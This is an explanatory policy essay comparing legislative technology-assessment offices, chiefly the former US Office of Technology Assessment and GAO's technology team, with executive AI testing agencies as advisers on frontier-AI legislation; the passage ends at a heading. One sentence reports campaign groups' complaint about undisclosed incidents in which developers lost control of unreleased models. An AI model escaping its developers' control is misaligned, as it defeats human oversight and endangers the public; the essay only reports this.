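# Technical advice on advanced AI: offices of the legislature compared with agencies of the executive

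## What technical advice lawmakers need about advanced AI

Technical advice to a legislature is expert analysis of what a technology can do, what harm it might cause and what a law could change. Most of its intended readers are not scientists. Two kinds of public body provide this advice on advanced AI. A legislative office works for a parliament or congress, which governs the office or commissions its studies. The best-known example is the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which served Congress from 1972 until it lost its funding in 1995. An executive agency is part of a government department and answers to a minister, a president or, in the European Union, the Commission. Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU have each created an executive agency to test or oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

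### A vote on mandatory testing

In December 2026 the US Congress has before it three substantial frontier AI bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, start a programme of model evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. They differ over who does the testing and what follows from it. Congress could instead give the job to the Energy Department, as a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would do, according to Biometric Update. It could also impose a "duty of care" on developers, which senators have debated, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Or it could keep the current voluntary review, which the Center for American Progress, a think tank, regards as licensing in all but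 name.

| Option | Who would test | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies, before internal or external deployment | Models must meet government safety standards; the commerce secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | No release without government approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |
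| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | No deployment without compliance; penalty of at least $1 million a day |
| Duty of care | The developer supplies proof on request | The commerce secretary can ask for evidence of reasonable steps to prevent harm |
| Practice in late 2026 | Government, in a voluntary review before release | No licence on paper; the Commerce Department has used export controls |

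A legislator choosing among these has to know what the models can do. This is hard because the SAFE AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders rarely see. In a letter to Senate leaders arguing for mandatory, independent evaluation, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that Congress and the public know little about the models' abilities. Leading developers have promised more transparency, but the promises are voluntary, so what lawmakers learn about an accident inside a company depends largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

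Lawmakers also need advice on the likelihood and size of the harm, because both end up in the wording of bills. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) quotes an industry draft under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage at some unknown date. The expected loss is $1 billion, the same as for a model certain to cause $1 billion of damage next month. An "imminent risk" test would catch the second model but might well miss the first. A member needs to know which kind of danger the experts have in mind to tell whether the clause is strict or has no practical effect.

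Lawmakers need someone to explain both what a test found and how far they can rely on it, including when they cannot rely on it much. A finding that a model cannot help an attacker means little if the testers spent only an afternoon on it, or tested a version with safety filters that a determined user could remove. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would partly address this problem by having the Energy Department use attack methods at least as strong as those it expects from real adversaries, and run blind evaluations where feasible.

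Finally, legislators need a forecast of what each option would do once in force. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin only after 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues point out, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the main testing regime would start in mid-2028, on models that nobody has yet built. For the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) gives 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including one on how an under secretary of commerce would license the independent verifiers. Which bill works better could depend on whether enough competent verifiers exist by then.

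Technical advice does not settle how much risk a country should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, and advisers should leave that judgment to elected members.

### What each kind of body can offer

Technology assessment is the study, for decision-makers, of what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy options. Staff in legislative offices do this mostly by reading existing research, interviewing specialists who disagree, and setting out what a government could do and at what cost. Such an office could compare the options in the table fairly for a member, or explain why two groups of researchers reach different estimates of the same danger. It would generally have to get test results from somebody else.

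Executive agencies can produce new evidence. They can test models before release, write testing standards for others, and in some cases enforce the rules. The US testing center, CAISI, shows how these jobs accumulate. A draft bill that Roll Call described in June 2026 would have had it write voluntary standards and evaluate US and foreign models, and would have authorized $100 million a year for three years. The SAFE AI Act would go much further and let CAISI require a company to observe limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. Each added power makes the agency better informed, but also gives it a stake in the answer when a committee asks whether its programme is working or whether the law should expand it.

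If neither a legislative office nor an executive agency has answered a lawmaker's question about AI, others will. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, which comes to more than 350 people. Some of the information they provide is useful, since the companies know their own systems best, but legislators have no easy way to check it. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has said that "we need to dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress" to legislate meaningfully.

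### The same advice under different constitutions

How much it matters that an adviser belongs to the executive depends on how the executive relates to the legislature.

In the United States, voters elect the president and Congress separately, and Congress cannot remove a president over a disagreement about policy. CAISI answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president, so its findings reach Congress through an administration that may want a different law than Congress does, or no law at all. Congress had the same problem in the 1960s. According to the Federation of American Scientists, committees that oversaw federal research relied on expert witnesses from the executive branch, who would also be spending the money.

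On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls affecting two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Members of both parties then asked the commerce secretary for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied (Office of Rep. Liccardo). In August, five Democratic senators were still asking which agencies and officials evaluate model risk (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). The release accompanying their letter, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), called the standards opaque. The White House had a framework for reviewing models, but IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that it had shared the outline with a handful of technology companies and had not published the specifics. Protect Democracy,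 a nonprofit group, sued to obtain the framework.

Congress can press agencies for information through their budgets and by subpoena, and the Senate can use its votes on many senior appointments. These are slow ways to find out what a model did in a test last week, and they work best when the majority wants to use them. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 under a Republican president, so Congress will probably have more reason to seek advice from outside the administration.

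In the United Kingdom, the government normally commands a majority in the House of Commons, and its ministers sit in Parliament. The leaders of the majority therefore already have access to the findings of the executive's testers at the UK AI Security Institute. A legislative office chiefly serves those who lack this access: the opposition, the government's own backbenchers (members without a ministerial post) and the cross-party committees that examine departments. Its work can help them improve an amendment or embarrass a minister, but it seldom leads Parliament to adopt a policy of its own, because the majority usually votes with the government.

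The European Parliament falls between the two. It elects the Commission's president, but the heads of national governments propose the candidate, and it approves or rejects the commissioners as a group. The Commission does not depend on a parliamentary majority in the way that a British government depends on one in the Commons. The Commission also drafts nearly all EU legislation, which Parliament then amends and adopts jointly with ministers from the member states. The Commission proposed the EU's AI law and now enforces its rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. A member of the European Parliament who wants to know whether those rules are working must either rely on the Commission's account or find another source.

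### Two ways for advice to go wrong

Industry capture occurs when money, jobs, access or a shared outlook biases an adviser's judgment in favor of the companies it assesses. This can happen without a bribe or a lie that an auditor could find. For example, an agency might see new models early only because developers volunteer them. Its testers find that one model gives substantial help to someone planning a cyberattack. The developer objects, and the agency's managers, who want to see the next model too, change "substantial" to "some".

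Lawmakers know who is paying when they are lobbied, but advice from a captured public body comes with no such warning. In October 2026, a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Critics could discount the text because they knew who had written it, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

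Political capture occurs when the interests of the government of the day or a party distort an adviser's judgment or restrict its freedom to publish. Suppose a government is about to announce a large investment by an AI developer, and its own testers conclude that the developer's newest model is unsafe to release. The minister's office asks for one more round of checks, which delays the report until a month after the announcement. The findings are unchanged, but parliament has already voted on a testing bill without them. A legislative office can also be captured if the party that controls its budget dislikes a study.

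The safeguard against both is an independent risk judgment, meaning a conclusion about danger that neither the developer nor the government of the day can change or withhold. Preventing them from withholding it deserves as much attention as preventing them from changing it. In the imaginary case of the investment, the testers' conclusion was accurate throughout but didn't help the legislature because it was withheld.

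### What makes advice usable, and how to compare the designs

Researchers in environmental policy have studied a similar problem, how to connect experts with decision-makers. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2003), David Cash and colleagues found that scientific advice is more likely to be effective when it is salient, credible and legitimate. Salient advice is relevant to the decision and arrives in time for it. Credible advice rests on adequate evidence and argument. Legitimate advice comes from a process that the people affected regard as fair and unbiased. Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to raise one of these qualities often lower another.

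In AI, an agency that works closely with developers gains credibility because it has handled the models, but it may lose legitimacy with people who distrust the companies. An office that sends every draft to reviewers from both parties and several disciplines gains legitimacy but publishes after the vote. The evidence for this trade-off comes from other fields, so some caution is needed. A related working paper by Cash, Clark, Alcock and others drew on US water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. None of those cases involved a few private companies owning what the scientists needed to study. If anything, that difference makes the conflict between credibility and legitimacy sharper for frontier AI.

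Legislative offices and executive agencies can be compared on resistance to capture, pace and independent risk judgment. A body's resistance to capture depends on who can cut its budget, replace its head, refuse it access or hire away its staff, and on whether anyone outside would notice if its conclusions softened. Pace is the time between the appearance of a new capability and advice that lawmakers can use, compared with the time between model generations. Independent risk judgment requires enough access for a body to reach its own conclusions and the freedom to deliver them unaltered. An office that can publish freely but has no access to unreleased models may only be able to report other people's tests, while an agency with excellent access may need a minister's permission to share what it finds.

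## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

The Office of Technology Assessment was the first agency of its kind. Houghton, the New York Republican who chaired its board, wrote in his tribute *In Memoriam* (1995) that Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had copied or adapted it by the time it closed.

### The 1972 Act

Congress created OTA through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, after a dispute over who would control the office. The bill that reached the House floor let the president appoint four members of the public to the governing board. According to *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995), Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, calculated that the president would in effect command seven votes to Congress's four. The House adopted his amendment, which filled the board with members of Congress, and passed the bill 256 to 118, with Republicans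 split almost evenly.

In its final form, the board had six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. Neither party held more than six votes, so any decision that required a majority of the board's members needed support from both. The board appointed a director for a six-year term and could dismiss the director early. The director sat on the board but could not vote.

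The board chose ten members of OTA's advisory council from science, engineering and public life, and the heads of two other congressional agencies held the remaining seats. The council could review OTA's plans and findings only when the board asked. The board approved OTA's first study, on generic drugs, before the council met, because Senator Edward Kennedy and others did not want to wait a month for the meeting. Kunkle links this treatment of the council to the 1975 resignation of its chairman, Harold Brown, then president of the California Institute of Technology.

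The Act gave OTA strong rights to information, requiring every executive department to supply data and technical help on request. The board could also subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and the Act's wording does not limit this power to government. In practice, OTA's staff did get access to sensitive material. A CIA memo, *Request from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, records a two-hour briefing for them on Soviet missile defense and laser research, including the gaps in what the agency knew.

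The office's statute barred it from running laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, so it depended on others for experimental results. The statute also let the board withhold a report from the public if the material fell under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, although the committees concerned would still receive it.

### From request to report

A committee chair could request a full assessment from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), either personally or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's board and director could also start studies. Most requests came from the chair and the senior minority member together, according to OTA's *The Assessment Process*. The idea for a study often came from OTA itself. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage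 Foundation, reported a Senate aide's complaint that OTA staff were continually "lobbying" legislators to request studies.

OTA's staff then checked whether they had the resources and whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. The director took a proposal to the board, which considered, among other things, whether the technology might have imminent or irreversible effects and whether OTA could add anything to existing knowledge. Board meetings averaged less than an hour, and members usually approved proposals by acclamation, because OTA's staff and the members' aides had already settled their differences.

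A typical core team consisted of a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant. The team hired contractors in industry and universities for large parts of the work. It also convened a panel of 12 to 20 experts and representatives of interested groups, such as companies, unions and consumer organizations, which met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticize drafts. OTA looked for panelists who disagreed and did not try to bring them to a consensus. Its staff kept responsibility for the conclusions.

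As many as 100 outside reviewers might then comment on the draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept, but the director and the board received a memo listing the main objections and OTA's answers to them. The board normally took about two weeks to authorize release. The report went to the requesting committee and a summary went to every member of Congress before OTA published the report.

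Some OTA reports made recommendations, although the reports are usually described as only setting out options. The Act does not forbid recommendations, but supporters of the 1972 bill had promised there would be none, because some colleagues feared losing authority to a new office. Five staff members examined 18 reports for *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review, and found explicit or implicit recommendations in seven. They considered the recommendations well supported in three.

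The same review found that OTA was better at explaining problems than at comparing solutions. Eight of the 18 reports contained little or no analysis of the options they listed, such as what each would cost or whether it would work. Project directors said they had most often developed options through staff brainstorming or by "sitting and thinking". This was a serious weakness for members deciding how to vote. Congressional staff nonetheless rated OTA highly, and several outside experts thought it was the best policy analysis group in the government.

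OTA said each full report took one to two years. The 1993 review put the average at 24 months, long enough for today's AI developers to release several generations of models. In 1984 a full report ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000. Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 from 1985, and temporary staff brought the total to about 200. Its annual budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. OTA's roughly 750 publications included background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service.

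### The crisis of 1977 and the repair

The board was evenly split between the parties, but there was still an early fight over partisan control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) recounts that in 1977 a *New York Times* columnist accused Kennedy, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the board, of taking over the office. Board members had their own aides working inside OTA, including Ellis Mottur, a program manager who had long been an assistant to Kennedy. When the first director, Emilio Daddario, resigned that year, critics accused Kennedy of trying to give Mottur the job. Mottur withdrew from consideration and later left OTA.

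Representative Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican, resigned from the board, complaining that Kennedy dominated the office. Appropriators cut the budget. Congress also capped OTA at 130 employees for fiscal year 1978, down from the 151 it had reported the year before.

Some of the evidence for a takeover is weak. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977*, Daddario wrote in his resignation letter that he had "always planned to leave" once OTA's first phase was over. Critics on the left called OTA a rubber stamp for the White House. But the presence of board members' aides on the staff was a real flaw. The Act balanced the votes on the board but did not stop members from giving staff jobs to their own people, who could influence a study long before any vote.

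Daddario's successor, Russell Peterson, a former governor of Delaware, tried to make the office more independent by drawing up his own list of priorities for study. Congress disliked this, and he lasted barely a year. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that funded OTA, said he had heard that most of its studies gathered dust in a warehouse, and he doubted whether Congress needed the office.

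The reforms reduced politicians' influence over the analysis. The board stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing advisory panels, but it kept control over which full assessments went ahead and when they came out. John Gibbons, a physicist who became director in 1979, ended the cost overruns on contracts, surveyed committees every year about what they needed, and kept OTA out of partisan fights. The political scientist Bruce Bimber later based a theory of the office on this kind of neutrality. By 1984 even Warner considered OTA's quality controls as careful as those of Congress's other support agencies.

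### The missile defense paper

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research that would eventually remove the threat of nuclear missiles. His Strategic Defense Initiative, which the press nicknamed "Star Wars", was to study weapons that could shoot missiles down, such as space-based lasers. OTA expected Congress to ask about it and hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former OTA employee, to examine the idea. Senators from both parties then asked OTA to publish his work in time for a hearing in April 1984.

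Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, concentrated on weapons that would hit Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. At that stage a missile is hot enough to see easily and still carries all its warheads. But the defense would have little time to act, because a missile like the American MX burns for only about three minutes. Studies for the Defense Department had found that a rocket of about the same size could finish burning in under one minute if it carried a quarter less payload, so the Soviet Union could cut that time by about two-thirds. It could also attack the defending satellites, or deliver nuclear weapons by bomber and cruise missile instead.

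Cities are so fragile that their defense has to be almost perfect. Carter concluded that the prospect of such a defense was "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on it. Nobody had yet built the necessary weapons, even in a laboratory, and he thought combining them into a reliable system would be harder than building them. He left open whether a less-than-perfect defense would be worthwhile, because that depended on what the country wanted it to achieve.

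The Pentagon complained within weeks that the paper contained "numerous errors" and "false conclusions", and on June 4 Deputy Defense Secretary William Taft asked OTA to withdraw it. A study team from the missile defense program and scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote detailed technical criticisms. Warner accused OTA staff of putting the political goal of discrediting the program ahead of balanced analysis.

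Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside reviewers: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent and William Perry, a former under secretary of defense. All three praised the paper and advised against withdrawing it, and OTA left it in circulation. Warner objected that none of them was sympathetic to missile defense, though he gave evidence only for Townes, who had opposed the program publicly. Kent's independence was open to question for a different reason, because Carter had thanked him in the acknowledgments for his help with the paper. The reviewers were well qualified, but OTA's defense of the paper would have been more convincing if the panel had included at least one supporter of the program.

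The critics also alleged that the paper revealed secrets. Carter and his OTA supervisor had shown a draft to an Army official, who warned them that it contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, and OTA published it without a formal clearance. Senator James McClure, an Idaho Republican, asked the FBI to investigate, but the FBI declined to act without a request from the board or an affected agency. Kunkle concludes that the charges did not hold up. But OTA had handled the clearance carelessly, and it later began drafting a standard clearance procedure with the Pentagon.

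An executive agency could hardly have done what OTA did. The Pentagon was developing the system under review and was part of the administration, but it could neither change Carter's conclusion nor withhold it. Carter had seen the secret evidence, because he had full access to classified studies and a higher security clearance than almost any congressional aide.

Yet this show of independence partly bypassed OTA's own board. Carter's paper was a background paper and, unlike a full assessment, could be published without the board's approval. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that Gibbons could spend on his own authority. Board members received it one day before its release, and one of them, Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, was angry enough afterwards to ask the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate. Many readers nonetheless took the paper for OTA's official judgment, and Gibbons strengthened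 that impression by reading long passages of it to the Senate.

The Office of Technology Assessment later completed a full assessment of missile defense systems that relied mainly on physical interceptors. It reported major uncertainties about their cost, effectiveness and ability to survive an attack. This finding was more cautious than Carter's, but it concerned a different kind of system, so it neither confirms nor refutes his. Conservatives did not forget the dispute, and in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Kunkle found that OTA largely avoided contentious issues after 1984, which protected its reputation, but one observer warned that it risked "becoming invisible".

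### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 on a promise to shrink the government, and the Senate Republican Policy Committee favored abolishing OTA. The House first voted to move OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million, according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a report from COSSA, an association of social science organizations. In the Senate, an amendment to save the office failed 54 to 45. Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to end it altogether, and OTA closed on September 29, 1995.

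The official reason for closing OTA was that it duplicated the work of other agencies. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the House bill, praised OTA's "good, solid professionals" but argued that other congressional agencies could do the same work. The Senate Appropriations Committee disagreed, at least about the Congressional Research Service. It thought a merger would harm the research service because the two agencies' methods and governance were so different. Six years later, Congress itself cast doubt on Packard's argument by paying its audit agency to try out technology assessment as a new line of work.

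The Federation of American Scientists blames low demand: too few members ever used OTA. Houghton's figures seem to contradict this. He counted 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees that OTA served each year, and at its busiest its staff testified more than once a week. But Houghton was a loyal defender of OTA, and his figures count committees, whose chairs controlled most requests for full assessments. An ordinary member could get a briefing or a background paper but could not order a major study. OTA may therefore have been busy even though most of the 535 members of Congress would hardly have missed it. The 1994 election probably made this worse, because it removed every Democratic chair, including many of the people who had been requesting OTA's studies.

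OTA's lateness was a real fault. A Congress lasts two years, so an average study could finish after the Congress that requested it had ended. The 1993 review reported frustration among congressional staff, and in December 1994 Robert Walker, the incoming Republican chair of the House Science Committee, announced that OTA's studies would have to become shorter if the office was to survive. But lateness only partly explains the closure. OTA had been slow for two decades without losing its funding, and it had shown that it could produce some good reports quickly. If speed had been Congress's main complaint, it could have demanded faster work, as Walker did, and kept the office.

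Partisan hostility is harder to assess. The missile defense dispute had convinced some conservatives that OTA was biased, and the 1993 review gave them some support. It found lapses of objectivity in seven of the 18 reports, and few included an option for a smaller federal role. But the reviewers heard no complaint that OTA favored one party. Republicans also led the effort to save the office. Houghton proposed the transfer to the research service, Representative Henry Hyde of Illinois spoke for it, and Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska worked to restore the money. Stevens had warned in 1984 that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office by taking on missile defense.

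The remaining explanation is that OTA was a symbolic cut. Its budget was less than 0.002 percent of federal spending, so closing it could not noticeably reduce the deficit, but it could show that Congress would cut its own budget before asking others to sacrifice. This appealed to some Democrats too. *Congressional Reform* (Hamilton, 1995), an Indiana Democrat's newsletter to constituents, argued that "Congress must take the lead in fiscal discipline" and welcomed the downsizing of OTA. According to CSRL, an advocacy group that wants to revive the office, former Democratic congressman Robert Filner said that Newt Gingrich, the Republican speaker of the House, "had to cut something" and that OTA lacked political support.

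The symbolic explanation best accounts for the timing, and it also fits the compromises that Congress rejected. One proposal in the Congressional Record would have kept OTA open with 15 percent less money, in line with the cut to the much larger General Accounting Office. Houghton's plan would have saved about a third of the budget and kept the core staff. Closing the office saved only trivially more than either plan, but it let members point to the abolition of a whole agency as an achievement. Weak demand helps explain why Congress chose OTA. The agency had admirers in both parties and among experts, but too few members would have been hurt politically by losing it. Late reports and suspicions of bias probably kept that group small.

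Congress ended the funding but never repealed the Act. Its text is still in the US Code, as PolicyRisk's *Title 2, The Congress* shows, and members have repeatedly introduced bills to revive the office. In principle Congress could restart OTA by appropriating money and appointing a new board. A revived office would have the right to demand information from any executive department, including the Commerce Department, where CAISI tests AI models. The office could not operate its own test facility unless Congress amended the Act.

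## Congress since 1995: the Government Accountability Office and bills for a new office

When OTA closed, Congress still had two support agencies that could take over parts of OTA's work. The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, answers members' questions and writes background reports on every subject Congress deals with. Because it has to work quickly and cover so many subjects, it seldom runs long technology studies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs and spending for Congress, has since built a technology team that is the closest thing Congress has to a successor to OTA.

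Both agencies serve a Congress with fewer experts of its own than it had when OTA existed. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, reports that committees employ just over half as many staff as at their peak in the early 1990s, and argues that lobbyists commonly influence or even write bills as a result. Kornberg and Kinsella (2023), in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress*, cite a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of senior congressional staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24 percent were "very satisfied" with what they had. The survey was taken before GAO created its technology team, so it doesn't measure how far GAO has since met this need.

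### GAO's technology team

GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019 with about 50 people and planned to expand it to as many as 140. GAO published close to 40 technology assessments between the team's creation and September 2025, according to a GAO statement in Duffany (2025), *Bring back the OTA*. The team also writes two-page "Spotlights", including one on AI agents in September 2025, and informally advises members of Congress and their staff. In November 2024 GAO issued its first report on emerging technologies that could affect Americans within ten years, and it plans to publish one every year.

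The team has no appropriation of its own. Congress funds GAO as a whole, at about $812 million in fiscal year 2025, and the comptroller general, who heads the agency, decides how much the team gets.

GAO begins a study when a law requires it or Congress requests it. It does the legally required work first, then takes requests from congressional leaders and senior committee members. Requests from individual members come last and often have to wait. The team designs the study, collects evidence and consults experts. It sends the draft to the agencies concerned for comment, usually for no more than 30 days, and often to outside experts as well. GAO staff who did not work on the study check its facts against the underlying documents. The member who asked for a report can delay its public release by up to 30 days but cannot stop it. OTA's board, by contrast, had to authorize the release of every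 full assessment.

GAO's habits come from auditing. Auditors usually measure an agency's performance against an existing standard, such as a law, a deadline or a budget, then look for the cause of any shortfall and recommend a remedy. Technology assessment often has no such standard. An analyst estimating how much harm next year's AI models will do has to extrapolate, weigh the views of experts who disagree, and explain how uncertain the answer is.

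Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on OTA's board, raised this problem in 1995, when Congress was considering whether GAO could replace the office. He described GAO's "staff, process, and traditions" as mainly those of an audit unit. Only 4 percent of its staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering, compared with 58 percent at OTA. He also pointed out that GAO had no bipartisan board to oversee its studies.

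His figures are long out of date. GAO has hired many more scientists, and its technology assessments now normally set out policy options instead of telling agencies what to fix. But it still has a single head and no board. Its auditing background also suits it to some questions a committee might ask about AI, such as whether CAISI had followed its own testing procedures, or whether the Commerce Department had a written standard when it restricted a model.

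### An AI assessment in practice

In May 2026 GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, a technology assessment, carried out on request, of how to measure US competitiveness in AI. GAO's researchers searched the literature for existing ways to measure a country's AI capabilities and reviewed the main reports on the subject. They also interviewed, surveyed and met experts from government, universities, industry and nonprofit organizations, but did not test any AI models.

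The competitiveness study probably took at least 19 months. GAO numbers its studies roughly in the order it opens them, and one with a slightly higher number, on how companies train and deploy generative AI, came out in October 2024, 19 months before the competitiveness study. OTA's studies took 24 months on average.

The result was a method for other analysts, who first choose an outcome that matters to policymakers, then pick indicators for it, analyze the data and develop policy options. The framework sorts factors into science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. For instance, if policymakers wanted to help US companies export AI, an analyst could rank the United States and its peers on their ability to influence global technical standards, and use the ranking to suggest policies.

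The framework is careful work, and it could keep a committee from judging the "AI race" by a single number such as private investment. But GAO did not use it to rank the United States against China, so a member would still have to commission another study. Competitiveness was also only part of what Congress needed to know in 2026. A senator deciding whether to vote for compulsory testing would learn little from the framework about how dangerous current models are.

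An earlier GAO assessment, published in April 2025, dealt more directly with risk. It examined the environmental and human effects of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. GAO found that companies generally did not report how much energy and water the technology used. It listed risks to people, including unsafe outputs and weak data privacy, but concluded that it was hard to make definite statements about them, partly because the technology changes quickly and private developers do not disclose some key technical information.

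### What GAO can demand to see

Federal law requires every executive agency to give the comptroller general the information GAO needs about the agency's duties, activities, organization and finances. If an agency refuses, the comptroller general can send a written demand, wait 20 days for an answer, notify the president and Congress, and eventually sue.

GAO cannot use this procedure to force the release of records about certain foreign intelligence work. The president or the White House budget director can block a lawsuit by certifying that the records fall into certain protected categories, such as internal deliberations, and that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. In 2002 GAO sued for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and a federal judge dismissed the case because the comptroller general had suffered no personal injury. Congress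 passed a law in 2017 affirming GAO's power to sue, but getting documents through a lawsuit is still slow.

These rights matter for AI because much of the government's evidence is in agency files. GAO could ask the Commerce Department for CAISI's test reports, methods and correspondence with developers. It could also ask for the evaluations behind the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. GAO must give records the same confidentiality required of the agency that supplied them. It could publish a judgment on whether the testing was sound, but would have to leave out a developer's trade secrets.

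The law does not give GAO the same rights over private companies, because GAO's job is to audit public spending and evaluate public programs. It can subpoena a private company's records only if another law or an agreement, such as many federal contracts, already entitles it to see them. If an AI developer sells a model to the Defense Department, GAO may be able to inspect records directly related to that contract. But the contract would not entitle GAO to see the developer's internal tests of an unreleased model that no agency has bought. Congress would have to pass a new law to give GAO that right.

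### Pressure on its budget and its independence

In June 2025 House appropriators approved a cut of $396.5 million to GAO, almost half its budget. CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* estimated that the cut put about 2,200 jobs at risk. Gene Dodaro, then the comptroller general, warned the appropriators in a letter that GAO would lose 63 percent of its staff. He said it would immediately stop all work requested by committees and move the staff to studies required by law. It would also end technical assistance to Congress and reduce investment in its science and technology capabilities.

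CSRL reported that technology assessment faced "outright elimination". Dodaro's letter was less drastic, since it described curtailing investment rather than closing the team. But his plan to stop requested work first would have threatened the team out of proportion to its share of the budget. Committees request technology assessments to prepare for future decisions, so these studies are easier to postpone than audits with legal deadlines.

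Congress did not adopt the cut, and the spending law of November 2025 kept GAO's budget at about $812 million. This still slightly reduced what GAO could pay for, because salaries and prices rise. Daniel Schuman, president of the American Governance Institute, which works to strengthen Congress, had told Duffany that GAO would have to reduce its staff even if its budget stayed the same.

Dodaro's 15-year term ended in December 2025, leaving GAO without a permanent head. The president nominates the next one, and the Senate votes on the nominee. A commission of congressional leaders from both parties and senior members of the two committees that oversee government operations recommends at least three candidates, but the president may nominate someone else. In the meantime, an official designated by the outgoing comptroller general runs the agency. This arrangement can last years, as it did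 when Dodaro was acting head from March 2008 until the Senate confirmed him in December 2010.

The vacancy came at a tense time because GAO had found in several 2025 decisions that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money Congress had appropriated. Schuman expected most members to focus on whether GAO could stay independent of the White House and to think less about its technology work.

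The president's role in choosing the comptroller general is a weakness in a body that is supposed to check the executive. A comptroller general sympathetic to the White House could probably weaken a study of CAISI just by assigning two analysts to it instead of ten. But only Congress can remove the comptroller general, through impeachment or a joint resolution for specific causes such as neglect of duty. The term is also so long that most presidents never fill the post, though the one who fills it next could influence GAO's work on AI until the early 2040s.

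### Experts on loan

Congress gets some of its technical staff through fellowships that outside organizations pay for. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973. TechCongress, a newer nonprofit, places computer scientists, engineers and other technologists with members and committees of both parties. A fellow typically stays about a year and does much the same work as other staff, such as preparing questions for a hearing or commenting on the text of a bill.

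Critics complain that donors gain influence through the fellows. InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*, a profile on a website run by a conservative research group, notes that a former Democratic staffer runs TechCongress and that the Ford Foundation and New America, which it calls left-of-center, supported its launch. This is weak evidence of bias, because the program also serves Republican offices.

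In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for fellows in congressional offices that worked on AI. Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from present harms to catastrophic risks and encourage licensing rules that favored large developers. Politico later reported that companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had helped fund AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific society's program.

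Defenders of the fellowships reply that some offices would otherwise have nobody who could read a technical report on a model, that the host office chooses the fellow and directs the work, and that fellows have to follow congressional ethics rules. The last two points are a good answer to the charge that donors give fellows instructions. They are less convincing on selection, because a donor does not need to instruct fellows if the program mostly recruits people who already share the donor's outlook. Naming the donors publicly would help members of Congress take this into account. Paying for technical staff from Congress's own budget would remove the problem and let people stay longer than a year.

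### Three proposals from 2026

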